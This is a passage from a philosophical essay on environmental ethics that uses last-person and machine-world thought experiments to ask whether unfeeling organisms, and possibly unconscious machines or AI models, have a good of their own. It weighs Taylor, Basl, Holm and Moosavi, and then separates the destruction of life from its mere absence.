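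Scherer's comparison improves on the last man case because Lifeless is a control. Someone who objected equally to the destruction of Lifeless and Flora would be valuing untouched nature, or objecting to destruction in general. Few people seem to value nature that broadly. Lamb suspects that even the most ardent environmentalists would find it odd to attribute intrinsic value to the molten rock deep inside the Earth. Someone who objects only to the destruction of Flora is responding to something about its organisms.

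She may still be thinking about their descendants, which might one day include animals that can enjoy their lives. To exclude this, suppose that Flora's star will sterilize the planet in a million years, too soon for anything sentient to evolve. The reaction would probably hardly change, since few people who dislike the idea of burning a forest are worried about what its descendants might become in hundreds of millions of years.

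Shortening the time much further would be a mistake, because it would remove most of the value that the case is supposed to test for. If the star were due to sterilize Flora tomorrow, hardly anyone would mind losing the planet today, but a biocentrist like Attfield could say the same, because only one day of flourishing would be at stake.

### Beauty without morality

A reader who imagines Flora will probably picture flowers and tall trees, and may want to save it for its beauty. Lynch and Wells (1998), in *Non-Anthropocentrism?*, argue that wild nature has only aesthetic value apart from its usefulness. They begin with a walker on a jungle trail who sees a large animal attacking a human being and shoots the animal dead. Most people would find nothing unethical in this, even if the animal was rare and magnificent. But someone who believes that all organisms have equal worth seems to have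 no reason to side with the human, and might even side with the animal because there are already so many people.

Lynch and Wells conclude that people who try to build an ethics around nature mistake aesthetic value for moral value. On their account, people have immediate moral duties of care, above all toward other people. The fitting response to beauty is quiet attention and a wish to protect the beautiful thing from careless damage. This wish can justify stopping people from driving through a national park, but protecting a human life in danger must come first.

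They don't discuss Routley's last man, but their distinction explains what is wrong with his act. He destroys living things that deserve reverence, and he has no excuse, because nobody's life is in danger. A person could condemn him for this without believing that he owes the trees anything.

The jungle story is a serious objection to biocentric egalitarianism, but it doesn't affect biocentrists who think a human being counts for much more than a leopard, because they would also shoot. The story is about a conflict between a human and a leopard, so it gives no evidence about whether unfeeling plants have some small weight when no person stands to lose by their survival.

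The aesthetic account also becomes harder to apply when the last person dies, because reverence is an attitude and nobody will be left to hold it. If the forest's beauty still counts, beauty must have value that doesn't depend on anyone seeing it, a view Moore called indubitable in 1903 and later gave up. If it doesn't count, the last man spoils nothing for anyone by arranging for the forest to burn after he dies.

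To test whether beauty explains the intuition, one has to imagine organisms that are ugly or invisible. If Flora were covered with gray slime that smells of rot, or if its only life were microbes in the pores of buried rock, the intuition would weaken a great deal. Some people may still want to protect the slime because life of any kind seems remarkable to them. But it is hard to feel that a last person would do something wrong by sterilizing a cubic mile of rock, even though the rock may contain far more organisms than any forest.

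This result is awkward for biocentrists, because their reasons for valuing redwoods also apply to microbes. Attfield's claim that a creature's flourishing can be desirable without being admirable is consistent with valuing slime, but intuition gives him little support here. A biocentrist might reply that people respond poorly to anything they can't picture, including the deaths of large numbers of strangers, and that their indifference to buried microbes is a similar failure. That may be true, but if our reactions depend so heavily on what we can picture, our warm response to redwoods is also poor evidence that organisms matter.

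### The reader's own values

Readers have to think about an unobserved world to consult their intuitions about it. If they picture a forest, they normally picture it in daylight, as a visitor would see it, and so put an observer back into the scene without noticing. Describing the forest in figures, such as tons of living tissue per acre, reduces this effect but probably also weakens the wish to save the forest.

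The other difficulty is that the forest's value might come from the reader's present wishes. In 1978, the philosopher Robert Elliot argued that if Routley wanted stands of mountain ash to survive in 2078, a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences had a reason to value their survival, even if nobody would feel any satisfaction at that time. More generally, Elliot described a theory on which things have value only because individuals value them, but the two needn't exist at the same time. On this theory, a forest could have intrinsic value in 2078 because someone had valued it for its own sake a century earlier.

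Lamb thinks preferences don't reliably support Routley's conclusion. If most people wanted the forests gone, the same reasoning would favor destroying them. The last man also prefers a dead planet, and destroying life would satisfy that preference even if he had arranged for the killing to start after his death. Routley made a similar complaint about economic decisions in his original paper, writing that a whale's survival shouldn't depend on what people know or see on television.

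One can try to rule out this explanation by imagining that nobody has ever cared about forests and that everyone finds them disgusting. Most people who love forests will say that burning them would still be wrong. But they are judging the imagined world by the values they have in this one, so Elliot's theory predicts their answer. No change to the story seems able to avoid this problem, because whoever reads it will have values.

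However, this matters less than it may appear to. Hyde, drawing on the Routleys, distinguishes the source of value from the things that have it. Human beings might be the source of all value and still value other things for those things' own sake. A parent's love, for example, comes from the parent but is directed at the child. Moreover, a sentientist's conviction that a dog's pain matters depends on her present attitudes as much as a biocentrist's conviction about moss does. If this dependence discredited the biocentrist's judgment, it would discredit the sentientist's too.

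### The last person and the machines

These controls allow a better test for a future of machines. Suppose that the last human being is dying on a space station above a planet whose only life is a drab, low-growing moss. Unconscious machines are about to break up the planet and turn it into computing hardware, but she can stop them. If she does, they will use a lifeless planet of the same size, which will serve them equally well. No animals exist anywhere, the local star will kill the moss before anything sentient can evolve, and nobody will ever visit either planet.

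The spare planet makes the machines' achievements the same in both outcomes. Her choice can't improve or harm their prospects, so it doesn't depend on whether machines have a good of their own. If there were no spare planet, she would be choosing between the moss and the machines, and a person might let the machines continue because of what they would compute.

The thought experiment should also require her to send the machines to one planet or the other, so that a reluctance to interfere doesn't decide the answer. To keep her character from affecting the answer, we can let a random process choose the planet and ask only which result she should hope for.

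As in the machine world with plants, a reader who thinks she should hope that the moss survives probably values life, or something that comes with it, apart from any experience. If she is indifferent, that is evidence that her earlier concern for the redwood was about beauty, animals or the man with the axe.

Someone who prefers to save the moss may not be a biocentrist. She might value the moss as a species, or as an intricate product of a long history. To test this, suppose the same moss grows on a thousand other planets. If she no longer minds what happens to the moss on this planet, she cared about its rarity, not the individual organisms. Her preference also doesn't show that she thinks we owe the moss anything.

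A harder problem is that sparing the moss requires no sacrifice, so even a very small doubt is enough to decide the choice. Readers may suspect that moss feels something, or that sentient life could evolve faster than the story allows. Even if they are told to assume otherwise, these doubts may still affect their reaction. The story could add a sacrifice, such as an hour of toothache for the last person if she spares the moss. A vague doubt would then be less likely to decide the choice, but the test would also miss anyone who thinks that moss matters a little and that toothache matters more.

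For the same reason, a preference for the moss in the version where keeping it requires no sacrifice does not show how much life matters. Someone could prefer the moss and still think its value is real but negligible beside that of anything conscious, which was Moore's early view of unseen beauty. The preference also does not show that a universe that never had any moss would be worse for lacking it, because the machines in this story destroy moss that is already growing.

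### How many people share these judgments

Philosophers often support these cases by saying what most people would think. Attfield says most people would judge Flora differently from Lifeless. Lamb says the Routleys' cases show many people that they value parts of nature for their own sake, but he doubts that many would agree with Benn about paintings. Arne Naess called the equal value of all life "an intuitively clear and obvious value axiom", at least for ecologists who work in the field. Sylvan, in a passage that Hyde quotes, replied that surveys would almost certainly not support this. He thought that value, like yellowness, is spread unevenly through the universe. These are all the philosophers' own estimates, given without a sample or a percentage.

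A survey could test intuitions about the value of life without observers by giving different groups different versions of a story about the last person alive. One group would read about a forest with animals, another about a forest without them, and others about slime, buried microbes or a lifeless canyon. Some participants would say whether the last person acts wrongly, and others would say which outcome she should hope for when she has no control over it. If agreement fell sharply when the animals were removed, that would be good evidence that animals explained much of the original reaction. Asking only whether nature is valuable for its own sake would not be enough, because someone could agree while thinking of deer, a favorite view or her grandchildren.

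No survey would have satisfied Mannison. In his paper doubting that the last man acts wrongly, he objected that the Routleys had to show that one response is correct, which counting responses can't do. He also asked what they could say to someone who doesn't share their intuition, apart from calling that person morally immature. He is right that a majority can be mistaken, but Routley's claim that the last man acts wrongly rests mainly on the reader's agreement. It would lose much of its support if most people, after thinking carefully about a planet of unfeeling plants, didn't mind what happened to it.

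## Deciding whether machines have a good of their own

Suppose the last person on the space station has no spare planet to offer, so if she saves the moss, the machines will run out of material and break down. A biocentrist would say that moss matters because it is organized toward ends. Its leaves take in water, its capsules release spores, and it does well or badly depending on whether they succeed. But the machines are organized toward ends too, since their pumps cool their processors and their robot arms replace worn bearings. If this kind of organization gives moss a good of its own, it seems to give the machines one as well. The unconscious machine world would then still have the kind of good that biocentrists value.

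According to *Consider the Xenobot*, environmental ethicists are nearly unanimous in denying moral standing to intelligent machines, on the grounds that artifacts are not alive and have no interests. A biocentrist believes that unfeeling things can have interests, so she has to explain why machines have none. If her answer is that machines aren't alive, she has to explain what about being alive gives a thing interests.

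### From functions to interests

What Moosavi calls the function argument leads biocentrists into this difficulty. It has three steps.

1. The parts of an organism have functions, as roots have the function of absorbing water.
2. An organism whose parts have functions is directed toward ends, such as surviving and reproducing.
3. Whatever helps an organism reach its ends is good for it, and whatever hinders it is bad for it.

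The argument depends on an account of what functions are. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Many biocentrists explain this with the selected-effect theory, according to which a part's function is the effect that past selection kept it for. People have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made a noise.

The selected-effect theory can also explain how a part can fail. Holm (2012), in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, reports an example from the philosopher Karen Neander in which most people suddenly go blind. On the selected-effect theory, eyes would still be for seeing, and most would be defective. If the function of eyes were whatever eyes usually do, eyes would no longer be for seeing, and nothing would be wrong with them. Biocentrists need a theory on which parts can be defective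 because they want to say that something has gone wrong with a tree whose roots no longer absorb water.

But people also select features for the things they make. A chef's knife has a curved blade that lets it rock and a sharp edge that makes fine cuts. If functional parts are enough to give a thing interests, washing the knife by hand is good for the knife itself. Most people think it only keeps the knife cutting well, which is good for the cook. Philosophers call this the problem of scope, and critics of biocentrism conclude that the argument can't show that trees have interests either.

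### Original and derivative goals

Paul Taylor replied that the goals of a machine are derivative, while those of a living thing are original. A knife is for cutting because cooks want to cut things, but a wild tree grows regardless of what anyone wants.

Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, examined synthetic organisms, which are both organisms and artifacts, and found no grounds for denying them a good of their own. As Moosavi explains, they considered two things Taylor might have meant by "derivative". The first is that machines exist only because they are useful to others, but a broken leg is bad for a sheep even though farmers bred sheep for their own use. The second is that only someone else's intentions can explain a machine's goals, but a daughter's goals are her own even if her parents' intentions help explain why she chose her career.

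Sheep and daughters have minds, so they are poor evidence about things without minds. Basl gives a better example in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014). If farmers abandon a field of corn, a drought is still bad for the corn, although the corn exists only because they planted it. This shows that an organism can have a good of its own even if people created it for their own use, but not that a knife has one. The corn's roots keep it alive whatever the farmers wanted, but it is hard to find anything a knife could succeed or fail at apart from what cooks want.

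Taylor's contrast may therefore separate corn from knives, but it is much less clear that it separates corn from the machines in the unconscious machine world. Those machines are useful to nobody. If they have redesigned one another for a million years, the intentions of their first makers explain very little about them. Their goals would be less derivative than those of a farmer's corn, on either interpretation of "derivative". So the contrast gives a biocentrist no firm reason to deny that these machines have a good of their own.

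### A history of natural selection

The philosopher Gary Varner proposed a stricter test. On his theory, an organism has a biological interest in whatever helps its parts perform their biological functions. An effect of a part is one of its biological functions if the organism has the part because that effect was adaptive for its ancestors. A tree has an interest in sunlight because its leaves need light for photosynthesis, which helped earlier trees survive. Natural selection did not produce can openers, so Varner concluded that they have no biological interests.

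Moosavi objects that Varner never explains why natural selection should give a thing a good of its own if design doesn't. Dunnington points out that such a view has an odd consequence, because a biocentrist who held it would have to say that plants had no ends if God had designed them for certain purposes.

Biologists may also be able to make organisms with no evolutionary past. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute copied a bacterium's genome and inserted the copy into a living cell whose own genome they had removed. Evolution had still shaped most of the result, so Holm imagines Arto, a single-celled organism that scientists have built entirely from nonliving materials. Arto has a membrane, a metabolism and a genome, and it can reproduce. If its membrane stops controlling what enters and leaves, Arto will die. On Varner's theory, this damage isn't against any interest of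 Arto's, although the same damage would be against a yeast cell's interests. Varner admitted that his theory left out some possible organisms and that this made his case for biocentrism partial.

Basl keeps the selected-effect theory but allows other kinds of selection. Moosavi quotes the definitions from his 2019 book, which amount to this:

- Something is good for a nonsentient organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends.
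- An organism has something as an end if and only if there was selection for it, at the level of individual organisms, in the population from which the organism descends.

In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl extends this approach to design. Arto's membrane has the function of filtering because its makers designed it to filter, so Arto has interests after all, but by the same reasoning clocks have interests too.

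A theory that bases interests on a history of selection has trouble with organisms that have no such history. Suppose that atoms come together by chance to form a cushion of moss exactly like the one on the homeowner's wall. Basl accepts that this organism would have no interests of the kind that selection produces. He compares it to gears that someone tosses over his shoulder and that happen to land as a clock. Nobody selected the gears for telling time, so the clock has no end that would be frustrated if nobody wound it. The example is persuasive because clocks are for people who want to know the time, but moss isn't for anyone. Both cushions would wither in a drought and recover in the rain, and it is hard to believe that the drought would be bad for only one of them.

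Selection can also favor traits that harm the organism, as when researchers breed mice with a gene that causes cancer. Holm objects that on Varner's theory the gene is supposed to cause cancer, although cancer is plainly not in the mouse's interest. Basl's broader theory has the same problem. He could reply that a tumor frustrates most of the mouse's other ends, but he would apparently still have to say that the tumor is good for the mouse in one respect.

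### Self-maintenance

Holm avoids these problems by ignoring the organism's history and looking at what it does now. He holds that something is in a nonsentient organism's biological interest if and only if it contributes to the organism's self-maintenance. He relies on the organizational theory of functions, which defines a part's function as its contribution to a system that maintains itself. For example, a heart pumps blood to the rest of the body, and the body keeps the heart alive. Holm's account implies that Arto has an interest in an intact membrane, that the chance moss has the same interests as the moss beside it, and that cancer is bad for the mouse.

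Self-maintenance is similar to autopoiesis but much easier to achieve. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to vaporize the wax that feeds it, and it creates air currents that bring in more oxygen. Holm's account therefore implies that flames and hurricanes have interests. He considers also requiring that the system produce distinct parts that each help maintain the whole, as a cell does and a flame doesn't. But he would rather accept that flames have interests, and he points out that these interests need not matter morally. Basl thinks this concedes too much, because he regards a hurricane as a perfect example of something with no functions or ends.

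Moosavi doubts that further requirements can save the organizational approach, which Hoffmann, another philosopher, has also explored. She cites Justin Garson's example of panic disorder. After one attack, a person watches her body for signs of another, and this watchfulness helps bring one on. She also avoids the place where the attack happened, so she has fewer chances to learn that her fears about it are false. Each part of the disorder helps keep it going, but doctors regard it as a dysfunction, and nobody thinks that persisting is good for the disorder itself.

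Holm claims that no artifact so far has maintained itself in the required way, but his own example of a candle flame seems to contradict this, since people already make candle flames. He grants that complex robots might one day maintain themselves and so have interests. The machines in the unconscious machine world would easily meet the basic requirement, since they mine, build and repair one another. They would probably meet the stricter one too, since their different parts help to maintain the whole. However, if no machine could last long without the others, the entire civilization may be what maintains itself. A biocentrist who follows Holm might then conclude that the machine world contains one being with a good of its own, rather than billions or none.

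### Corkscrews, computers and the last woman

Basl and Sandler accept that ordinary artifacts have a good of their own. They admit that this counts against their view, but they think every other way of dealing with synthetic organisms is worse. In his 2014 paper, Basl argues more cautiously that if organisms that cannot feel have interests because they are organized toward ends, then unconscious machines have such interests too.

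In his later book, Basl turns this into a dilemma for biocentrists. According to Dunnington, Basl thinks that only selection could give an unfeeling organism a welfare. Biocentrists who reject this explanation have to give up the claim that plants have a welfare, while those who accept it, and who think that welfare brings moral standing, have to extend moral standing to corkscrews and computers too.

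Basl's own answer is that welfare alone doesn't give a thing moral standing, and he supports it with a variation on the last man argument. The last woman on Earth is deciding whether to shut down or destroy her remaining artifacts before she dies, and Basl thinks she has no obligation to spare them. Suppose one of them is a toaster with the same kind of welfare as a tree. If the toaster's welfare gives her no reason to spare it, then a tree's welfare gives the last man in the original argument no reason to spare the tree.

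Moosavi agrees that the woman may destroy her artifacts, but she doesn't think this supports Basl's conclusion. The woman may be free to smash the toaster either because its interests don't matter or because it has no interests. If it has none, we can't infer anything about trees from her case. Many people who would condemn the last man for felling a redwood wouldn't mind about the toaster, which suggests they don't think the two have the same kind of good. But reactions to the last man seem to depend heavily on beauty and animals. Someone who cares no more about a patch of slime than about a toaster has little reason to resist Basl's comparison.

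In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl gives practical reasons to ignore the interests of unconscious machines. People usually use machines as their makers intended, so conflicts are rare. When a conflict arises, he thinks interests rooted in a person's attitudes and preferences take priority. For example, someone who doesn't want children may impair her own ability to have them, even though this frustrates a biological function. He also thinks biologists could permissibly grow and destroy a million trees to learn something important about the origins of plant life, if this had no harmful side effects. Moosavi replies that it isn't clear why even a person's weakest whim should outweigh the interests of a machine, if machines have interests at all.

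These practical reasons don't help much with the unconscious machine world, because nobody uses its machines and nobody in it has preferences that could take priority. Basl does consider conflicts between unfeeling things, such as a parasitic plant and its host, but he replies that they raise no question about what to do unless an agent can intervene, and then the agent's own preferences are also at stake. However, people alive now may be able to influence which future comes about, and someone might care only about choosing the better one. She would have to take into account any moral standing the unconscious machines have. If, as Basl later claims, this kind of welfare never brings moral standing, she could ignore the machines, but she would also have to ignore the moss.

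### Who benefits from a function

Moosavi thinks a biocentrist can avoid Basl's dilemma by no longer trying to derive benefits from causes. She uses two examples from the philosopher Mark Bedau. In one, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but we wouldn't say the stick is there in order to create backwash, or that staying there is good for it. In the other, the crystals that form clay copy themselves and meet the conditions for natural selection, but nobody thinks clay has ends. Selection can explain why a kind of crystal became common without making anything good for the crystals.

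She also argues that Basl misidentifies who benefits when something achieves an end. Eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits from seeing, not her eyes. An exercise routine is meant to make someone fitter, but the routine itself gains nothing. On Basl's account, whatever has an end benefits when that end is achieved, so the account seems to give organs and exercise routines interests of their own.

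Moosavi prefers a value-based theory of functions, which Bedau and Peter McLaughlin have defended. On this theory, saying that the heart's function is to pump blood already assumes that pumping is good for something. Functions are evidence that a being with interests exists, but they don't create one. Her version of the function argument has four premises.

1. Living organisms are functionally organized and directed toward goals.
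2. Wherever there is a function, something with a good of its own benefits from it.
3. At least some functions of an organism's parts don't depend on the interests of anything outside the organism.
4. The beneficiary of those functions must therefore be the organism itself.

Artifacts fail at the third premise. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want it for. If an identical object came into existence in a world without people, it would have no functions. A Merino sheep has long wool because breeders wanted wool, but its heart and legs would have functions even if nobody had any use for sheep. By the same reasoning, Arto has a good of its own and the chef's knife does not.

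This is probably the best explanation of why corn has a good of its own and a knife doesn't. It also explains what Taylor may have had in mind, since on this account a goal is derivative if it counts as a goal only because it serves something else. Offspring complicate the fourth premise because they also lie outside the organism. Much of what drives a salmon upstream may benefit its young and not the salmon. But its gills keep the salmon itself alive, and the argument needs only one such function.

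Moosavi acknowledges that her argument works only if the value-based theory is correct. Many philosophers of biology reject that theory because they want to explain functions without mentioning value. Her argument shows what people commit themselves to when they attribute functions, but it can't independently establish which things have interests or what those interests are. A sentientist could therefore avoid her conclusion by treating "the function of roots" as shorthand for what roots did that helped earlier plants survive.

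Moosavi's argument is especially hard to apply after humans are gone. Suppose a cooling pump in the unconscious machine world becomes blocked. One could say that the pump lost its function when the last person died, since it no longer benefits any human, and that the blockage is no more a malfunction than a landslide that blocks a river. But an engineer who saw the pump would probably say that it was for cooling and had stopped working properly. If the engineer is right, the pump's function must benefit something, and only the machines are left to benefit. Moosavi's reasoning would then give the machines a good of their own, as it does for moss. She denies that machines that serve us have such a good, but her argument doesn't settle whether the parts of machines that serve nobody have functions.

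### Four kinds of machine

The tests can be compared by applying them to four things that have no experiences: a knife, a data center, an AI model and an imaginary lineage of machines that build copies of themselves. Developers keep the versions of the AI model that perform well and retire the others. In the machine lineage, the copies vary slightly, some variants leave more copies than others, and no designer interferes.

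| Test for having a good of its own | Knife | Data center | AI model | Machine lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its goals are original | No | No | Doubtful | Probably, after many generations |
| It is a product of natural selection | No | No | No | Yes |
| It is a product of selection or design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It maintains itself | No | Partly | No | Only if its members also repair and supply themselves |
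| Its parts have functions that benefit nothing else | No | No | No | Only if its parts have functions at all |

The data center partly maintains itself because it can increase its cooling when its computers heat up. But technicians replace its failed parts, and a power company supplies its electricity. Like a candle flame, it controls some of the conditions it needs to keep going.

The AI model makes Basl's test look doubtful. In a note, Basl says that designers can give ends to a thing by setting up a process that imitates natural selection, as some computer simulations do. Keeping some versions of a model and retiring others seems close enough to such a process. If developers kept a version because users liked its answers, one of its ends would be to please users, and anything that made its answers more pleasing would be good for it. If they kept it because it scored well on an exam, a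 high score would be good for it, even if the exam measured nothing worthwhile.

It is also unclear whether these interests would belong to the stored file, to each running copy or to the whole series of versions. If they belong to the file, retiring the file is bad for it. If they belong to the series, retiring the file may be good for the series, because a better version takes its place. A biologist can usually identify the organism that a drought harms, but with machines the answer depends on which of these things we choose to treat as the individual.

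A machine in this lineage could reproduce without maintaining itself. It might build three copies of itself and then rust. Natural selection would still have shaped it, so it would pass Varner's test if natural selection is what matters. He might exclude it because his definition mentions only organisms, but then being an organism would be the condition that matters, and he would have to explain why.

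A biocentrist might want to exclude clay crystals from moral consideration because they are so simple, but that reason wouldn't exclude the machine lineage, whose members could be more complex than moss. None of the tests in the table clearly rules out every possible machine.

### Machines as the next form of life

A different response is to accept that some machines would be alive. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. He divides it into three stages. Bacteria evolve but can't redesign themselves, humans can redesign much of their behavior by learning, and life in the third stage would redesign its body as well. In *Novacene* (2019), the scientist James Lovelock predicted that intelligent machines would develop from today's AI and become a new form of life. If such machines are alive, a future that contains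 them isn't lifeless, even if every plant and animal has died.

Whether the machines would be alive depends on the definition of life. The machine lineage counts as living on Tegmark's definition if its members stay as complex as their ancestors. A computer virus that copies itself between laptops might count too. A mule can't reproduce, so a defender of this definition has to say either that a mule is alive because its cells can divide, or that the definition applies to populations and not to each organism.

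The theory of autopoiesis gives a different result, because it requires a living system to keep producing its own parts and boundary. A robot that gets its parts from a factory doesn't do this. The whole machine civilization might, if its factories and mines kept producing one another and it maintained a boundary with its surroundings. The civilization would then be a single living thing, and most of the machines in it would be no more alive than the molecules in a cell. Other definitions, such as Michael Mautner's, require genes and proteins, so they exclude all metal machines.

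A biocentrist can't settle the moral question by choosing one of these definitions. If she adopts Tegmark's, she still has to ask whether a computer virus has a good of its own, and if she requires genes and proteins, she has to explain why these molecules matter morally. She believes humans have reason to care about moss-like organisms on another planet, and she would probably still care about them if chemists discovered that they had neither genes nor proteins but grew, healed and reproduced much as moss does. People can also disagree about whether biological viruses are alive without thinking that their duties to viruses depend on the answer.

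Lovelock did not expect the new form of life to replace the old one, at least at first. He thought the machines would need a cool planet and would therefore want to preserve the organisms that help regulate the Earth's temperature. This would give machines a reason to protect forests, but only because forests are useful to them. The machine world with plants is designed so that the plants are of no use to the machines, so Lovelock's prediction doesn't help to decide whether those plants matter for their own sake.

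### What each answer implies

If a biocentrist decides that unconscious machines have a good of their own, she can no longer call the unconscious machine world empty, because on her view anything with a good of its own has moral standing. That world would be better than the barren world, and perhaps much better. She could still rank the machine world with plants higher, because it contains the same machines and many other beings whose good counts. But if machines replaced the plants, she would find it harder to say that the later world was worse. If machines and oaks have equal worth, as Taylor believed all organisms do, replacing a forest with an equal number of thriving machines would leave just as many beings with moral standing. She could still condemn the felling of the forest.

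Basl concludes that neither moss nor unconscious machines have moral standing. The barren world, the unconscious machine world and the machine world with plants would then rank equally on the good of individuals, as they do for a sentientist. Dunnington reports that Basl also rejects the moral standing of species and ecosystems. Basl argues that natural selection rarely acts on whole species and never on ecosystems, so they lack the kind of ends he thinks organisms have. Dunnington points out that a biocentrist could still try to base moral standing on something other than welfare. That would require a new argument, because Goodpaster and Taylor both began from the idea that people can benefit or harm a plant.

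Most biocentrists want to say that only organisms have a good of their own. As long as knives, data centers and today's AI models have no experiences, Moosavi gives biocentrists a good reason to exclude them, because their functions depend on what people want. To exclude the machines in the unconscious machine world, a biocentrist must add that the machines' parts have no functions, or that something else about organisms is essential to having a good of one's own. She might point to metabolism, as Jonas did, but she would have to explain why it matters morally. Engineers might also one day build a machine that, like an organism, had to keep replacing its own material to survive.

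She can therefore defend her preferred ranking only for some kinds of machine. If the machines are tools that kept running after their users died, she can say that the unconscious machine world contains nothing with a good of its own. If they repair themselves, reproduce and have parts that work for nobody else's benefit, she has no clear reason to count the moss but not the machines. The last person on the space station would then have to weigh the good of the moss against the good of the machines.

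## Separating the destruction of living things from the absence of life

Suppose the machines are tools that kept running after their users died, and have no good of their own. The unconscious machine world then contains nothing that a biocentrist values for its own sake. She may judge it more or less bad depending on how it came about, because two very different histories could lead to it.

In the *conversion* scenario, machines turn the biosphere into computing hardware within a decade. They clear the forests, dredge the seabed and bake the microbes out of the rock. In the *warming* scenario, humanity dies out peacefully as people have fewer children, the machines move to other stars, and life on Earth continues for roughly another billion years, until the Sun grows too hot. Nobody destroys anything, but the machines' makers failed to send seeds and spores along when they could have done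 so with almost no extra effort.

Someone who objects only to the conversion objects to the destruction of living things, while someone who also objects to the lifeless outcome of the warming thinks the absence of life is bad even if nobody caused it. People who imagine a future without life probably picture something like the conversion, so their horror is weak evidence that they object to the absence of life itself.

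The warming also contains a billion more years of life than the conversion, and a person could prefer it for that reason alone. A better test of whether she minds the absence of life is to compare the warming with a version in which the machines take moss to other planets, where it keeps growing after the Earth is sterile.

A sentientist condemns the conversion because it kills animals that can feel. She may also regret the warming, since the last animals presumably die of heat and hunger and have no successors to enjoy life, but she does not regret the loss of the moss. If the conversion began after the last sentient animal had died, she would not object to it on behalf of the organisms it destroyed.

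### What Taylor's duties cover

The conversion harms wild organisms on an enormous scale, which violates Taylor's duty not to harm them, but it is less obvious who does wrong. If unconscious machines are not moral agents, his duties do not bind them. The blame then lies with the people who built the machines, provided they could have foreseen the harm.

In his 1981 essay, Taylor wrote that volcanic eruptions and ice ages would still disturb ecosystems after humans had gone, and that living communities could recover from them as they often had before. Life could not recover from the warming caused by the Sun, but no agent would have wronged living things.

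Parts of the essay do suggest that someone should have arranged a rescue. Taylor thought that respect for nature includes being ready to promote the good of wild organisms as well as protect it. He also held that a population does well partly by lasting from generation to generation. A population of moss could therefore benefit from a place on the machines' ships, even if all the plants that left Earth died on the journey and only their spores grew.

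This falls well short of a duty to keep life in the universe. People have a reason to help a population only while it exists, so that reason ends when the last moss dies. Taylor also confined his theory to wild organisms in the Earth's natural ecosystems. He did not deny that organisms people breed and manage for human purposes have a good in the same sense, but he offered no principles for treating them, so moss in a ship's greenhouse would probably fall outside his ethics. The duty of restitution adds little support, because the organisms that die in a billion years are not the ones that people wronged by clearing forests.

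*Paul Taylor*, a set of course notes, compares Taylor's position to Tom Regan's, extended from sentient creatures to all life. Regan thought that individual animals have rights but species do not, so the last two members of a rare species have no stronger claim than two members of a common one. If Taylor's duties work the same way, killing the last two oaks on Earth wrongs two oaks, just as killing any other two would. Given his remarks about populations, Taylor could add that the killing is also bad for the population, but not that it is bad for oaks that would have grown later.

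### Taylor on human extinction

Taylor observed in 1981 that humans depend on plants and animals, but wild plants and animals don't depend on humans. Every human could disappear without significant harm to wild plants and animals, and many of them would be much better off. In his 1986 book, Taylor imagined that the Earth's community of life would most likely greet the end of the human epoch with a hearty "Good riddance!" He listed human activities that would stop, including building airports over natural habitats and poisoning soil.

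He believed people owe one another respect as persons, so he was not arguing that anyone should kill people. But his remark shows that a biocentrist need not oppose human extinction. If people freely stopped having children and forests grew over the cities, a biocentrist could welcome the result. Anyone who thinks humanity should continue needs a further reason, such as the value of human experience or achievement.

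In 1981 Taylor made his prediction on the condition that humans do not destroy all other creatures along with themselves. In the conversion, human technology does destroy them. The warming raises a different problem, because Taylor also wrote that human presence is not needed. That claim is plausible for the next few million years but probably false over a billion, since other organisms cannot leave a warming Earth, apart from any microbes on rocks that an asteroid impact happens to throw into space. If the survival of life matters, other species have a stake in the survival of at least one species that can build spacecraft, or in what that species does before it dies out.

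### Going extinct and being extinct

Philosophers who write about human extinction distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some think only the process can be bad, because it causes suffering and cuts lives short. They see nothing to regret if everyone freely decides not to have children. Others think being extinct is a further loss. Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from a utilitarian point of view, a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent.

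Biocentrists can disagree about life as a whole in the same way. If only the process matters, the end of life is only as bad as the harm it does to the organisms that undergo it. The conversion is still bad on this view, but less so than one might expect. An oak may lose centuries of growth, but an annual grass has at most a few months left, and many bacteria would soon have divided or died anyway. The conversion mostly prevents later organisms from existing, and these do not go through the process.

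Suppose instead that the machines leave every plant alone but release a substance that permanently stops seeds and spores from sprouting. Each plant lives out its normal life and sheds its seeds. Most seeds fail to sprout even in a good year, so the last generation of seeds fares only a little worse than earlier ones. Within several thousand years, the land is bare. Someone who thinks that only the process of destruction matters has little to object to. She could say that a plant's good includes having descendants, but it is hard to see how the fate of its seeds can harm a tree that has already died.

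Most biocentrists would probably think something terrible had happened. If so, they count the absence of later plants as a further loss and need a theory that explains why it is one.

Parfit's comparison between killing 99 percent of people and killing everyone also applies to life as a whole. After an asteroid impact that killed 99 percent of all organisms, the survivors' descendants could fill the Earth again within some millions of years. An impact that killed everything would end that possibility. If the absence of life is a further loss beyond the deaths themselves, losing the last one percent would be far worse than losing any other one percent. Buried microbes, which attract little sympathy for their own sake, might then be the most important organisms on the planet because of what could evolve from them.

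Attfield's consequentialist biocentrism can explain the further loss, because a reason to promote flourishing can concern organisms that don't yet exist. The warming is therefore bad because all the flourishing that could have followed on other planets never happens. The strength of the reason for a rescue depends on its cost, and a few packets of spores would cost the machines' makers very little.

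However, if only the amount of flourishing matters, destroying life is no worse than failing to create the same amount. Sterilizing a mossy planet would be no worse than declining to plant moss on an identical bare one, since both choices forgo the same amount of flourishing. Few people would judge the two alike. A biocentrist who wants to condemn the sterilization more severely can add a separate duty not to destroy, much like Taylor's. She would then think that the conversion is wrong both because it reduces flourishing and because it violates this duty, while the warming is regrettable only because it leaves less flourishing.

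### Species as lines of life

The American environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston thought that extinction destroys more than individual organisms. He regarded a species as a historical line of life, in which each organism inherits a form from its ancestors and passes it on. Killing the last bears ends that line as well as their individual lives, and the line cannot be restarted. On this view, the substance that stops seeds from sprouting does enormous damage even if it never harms a mature plant.

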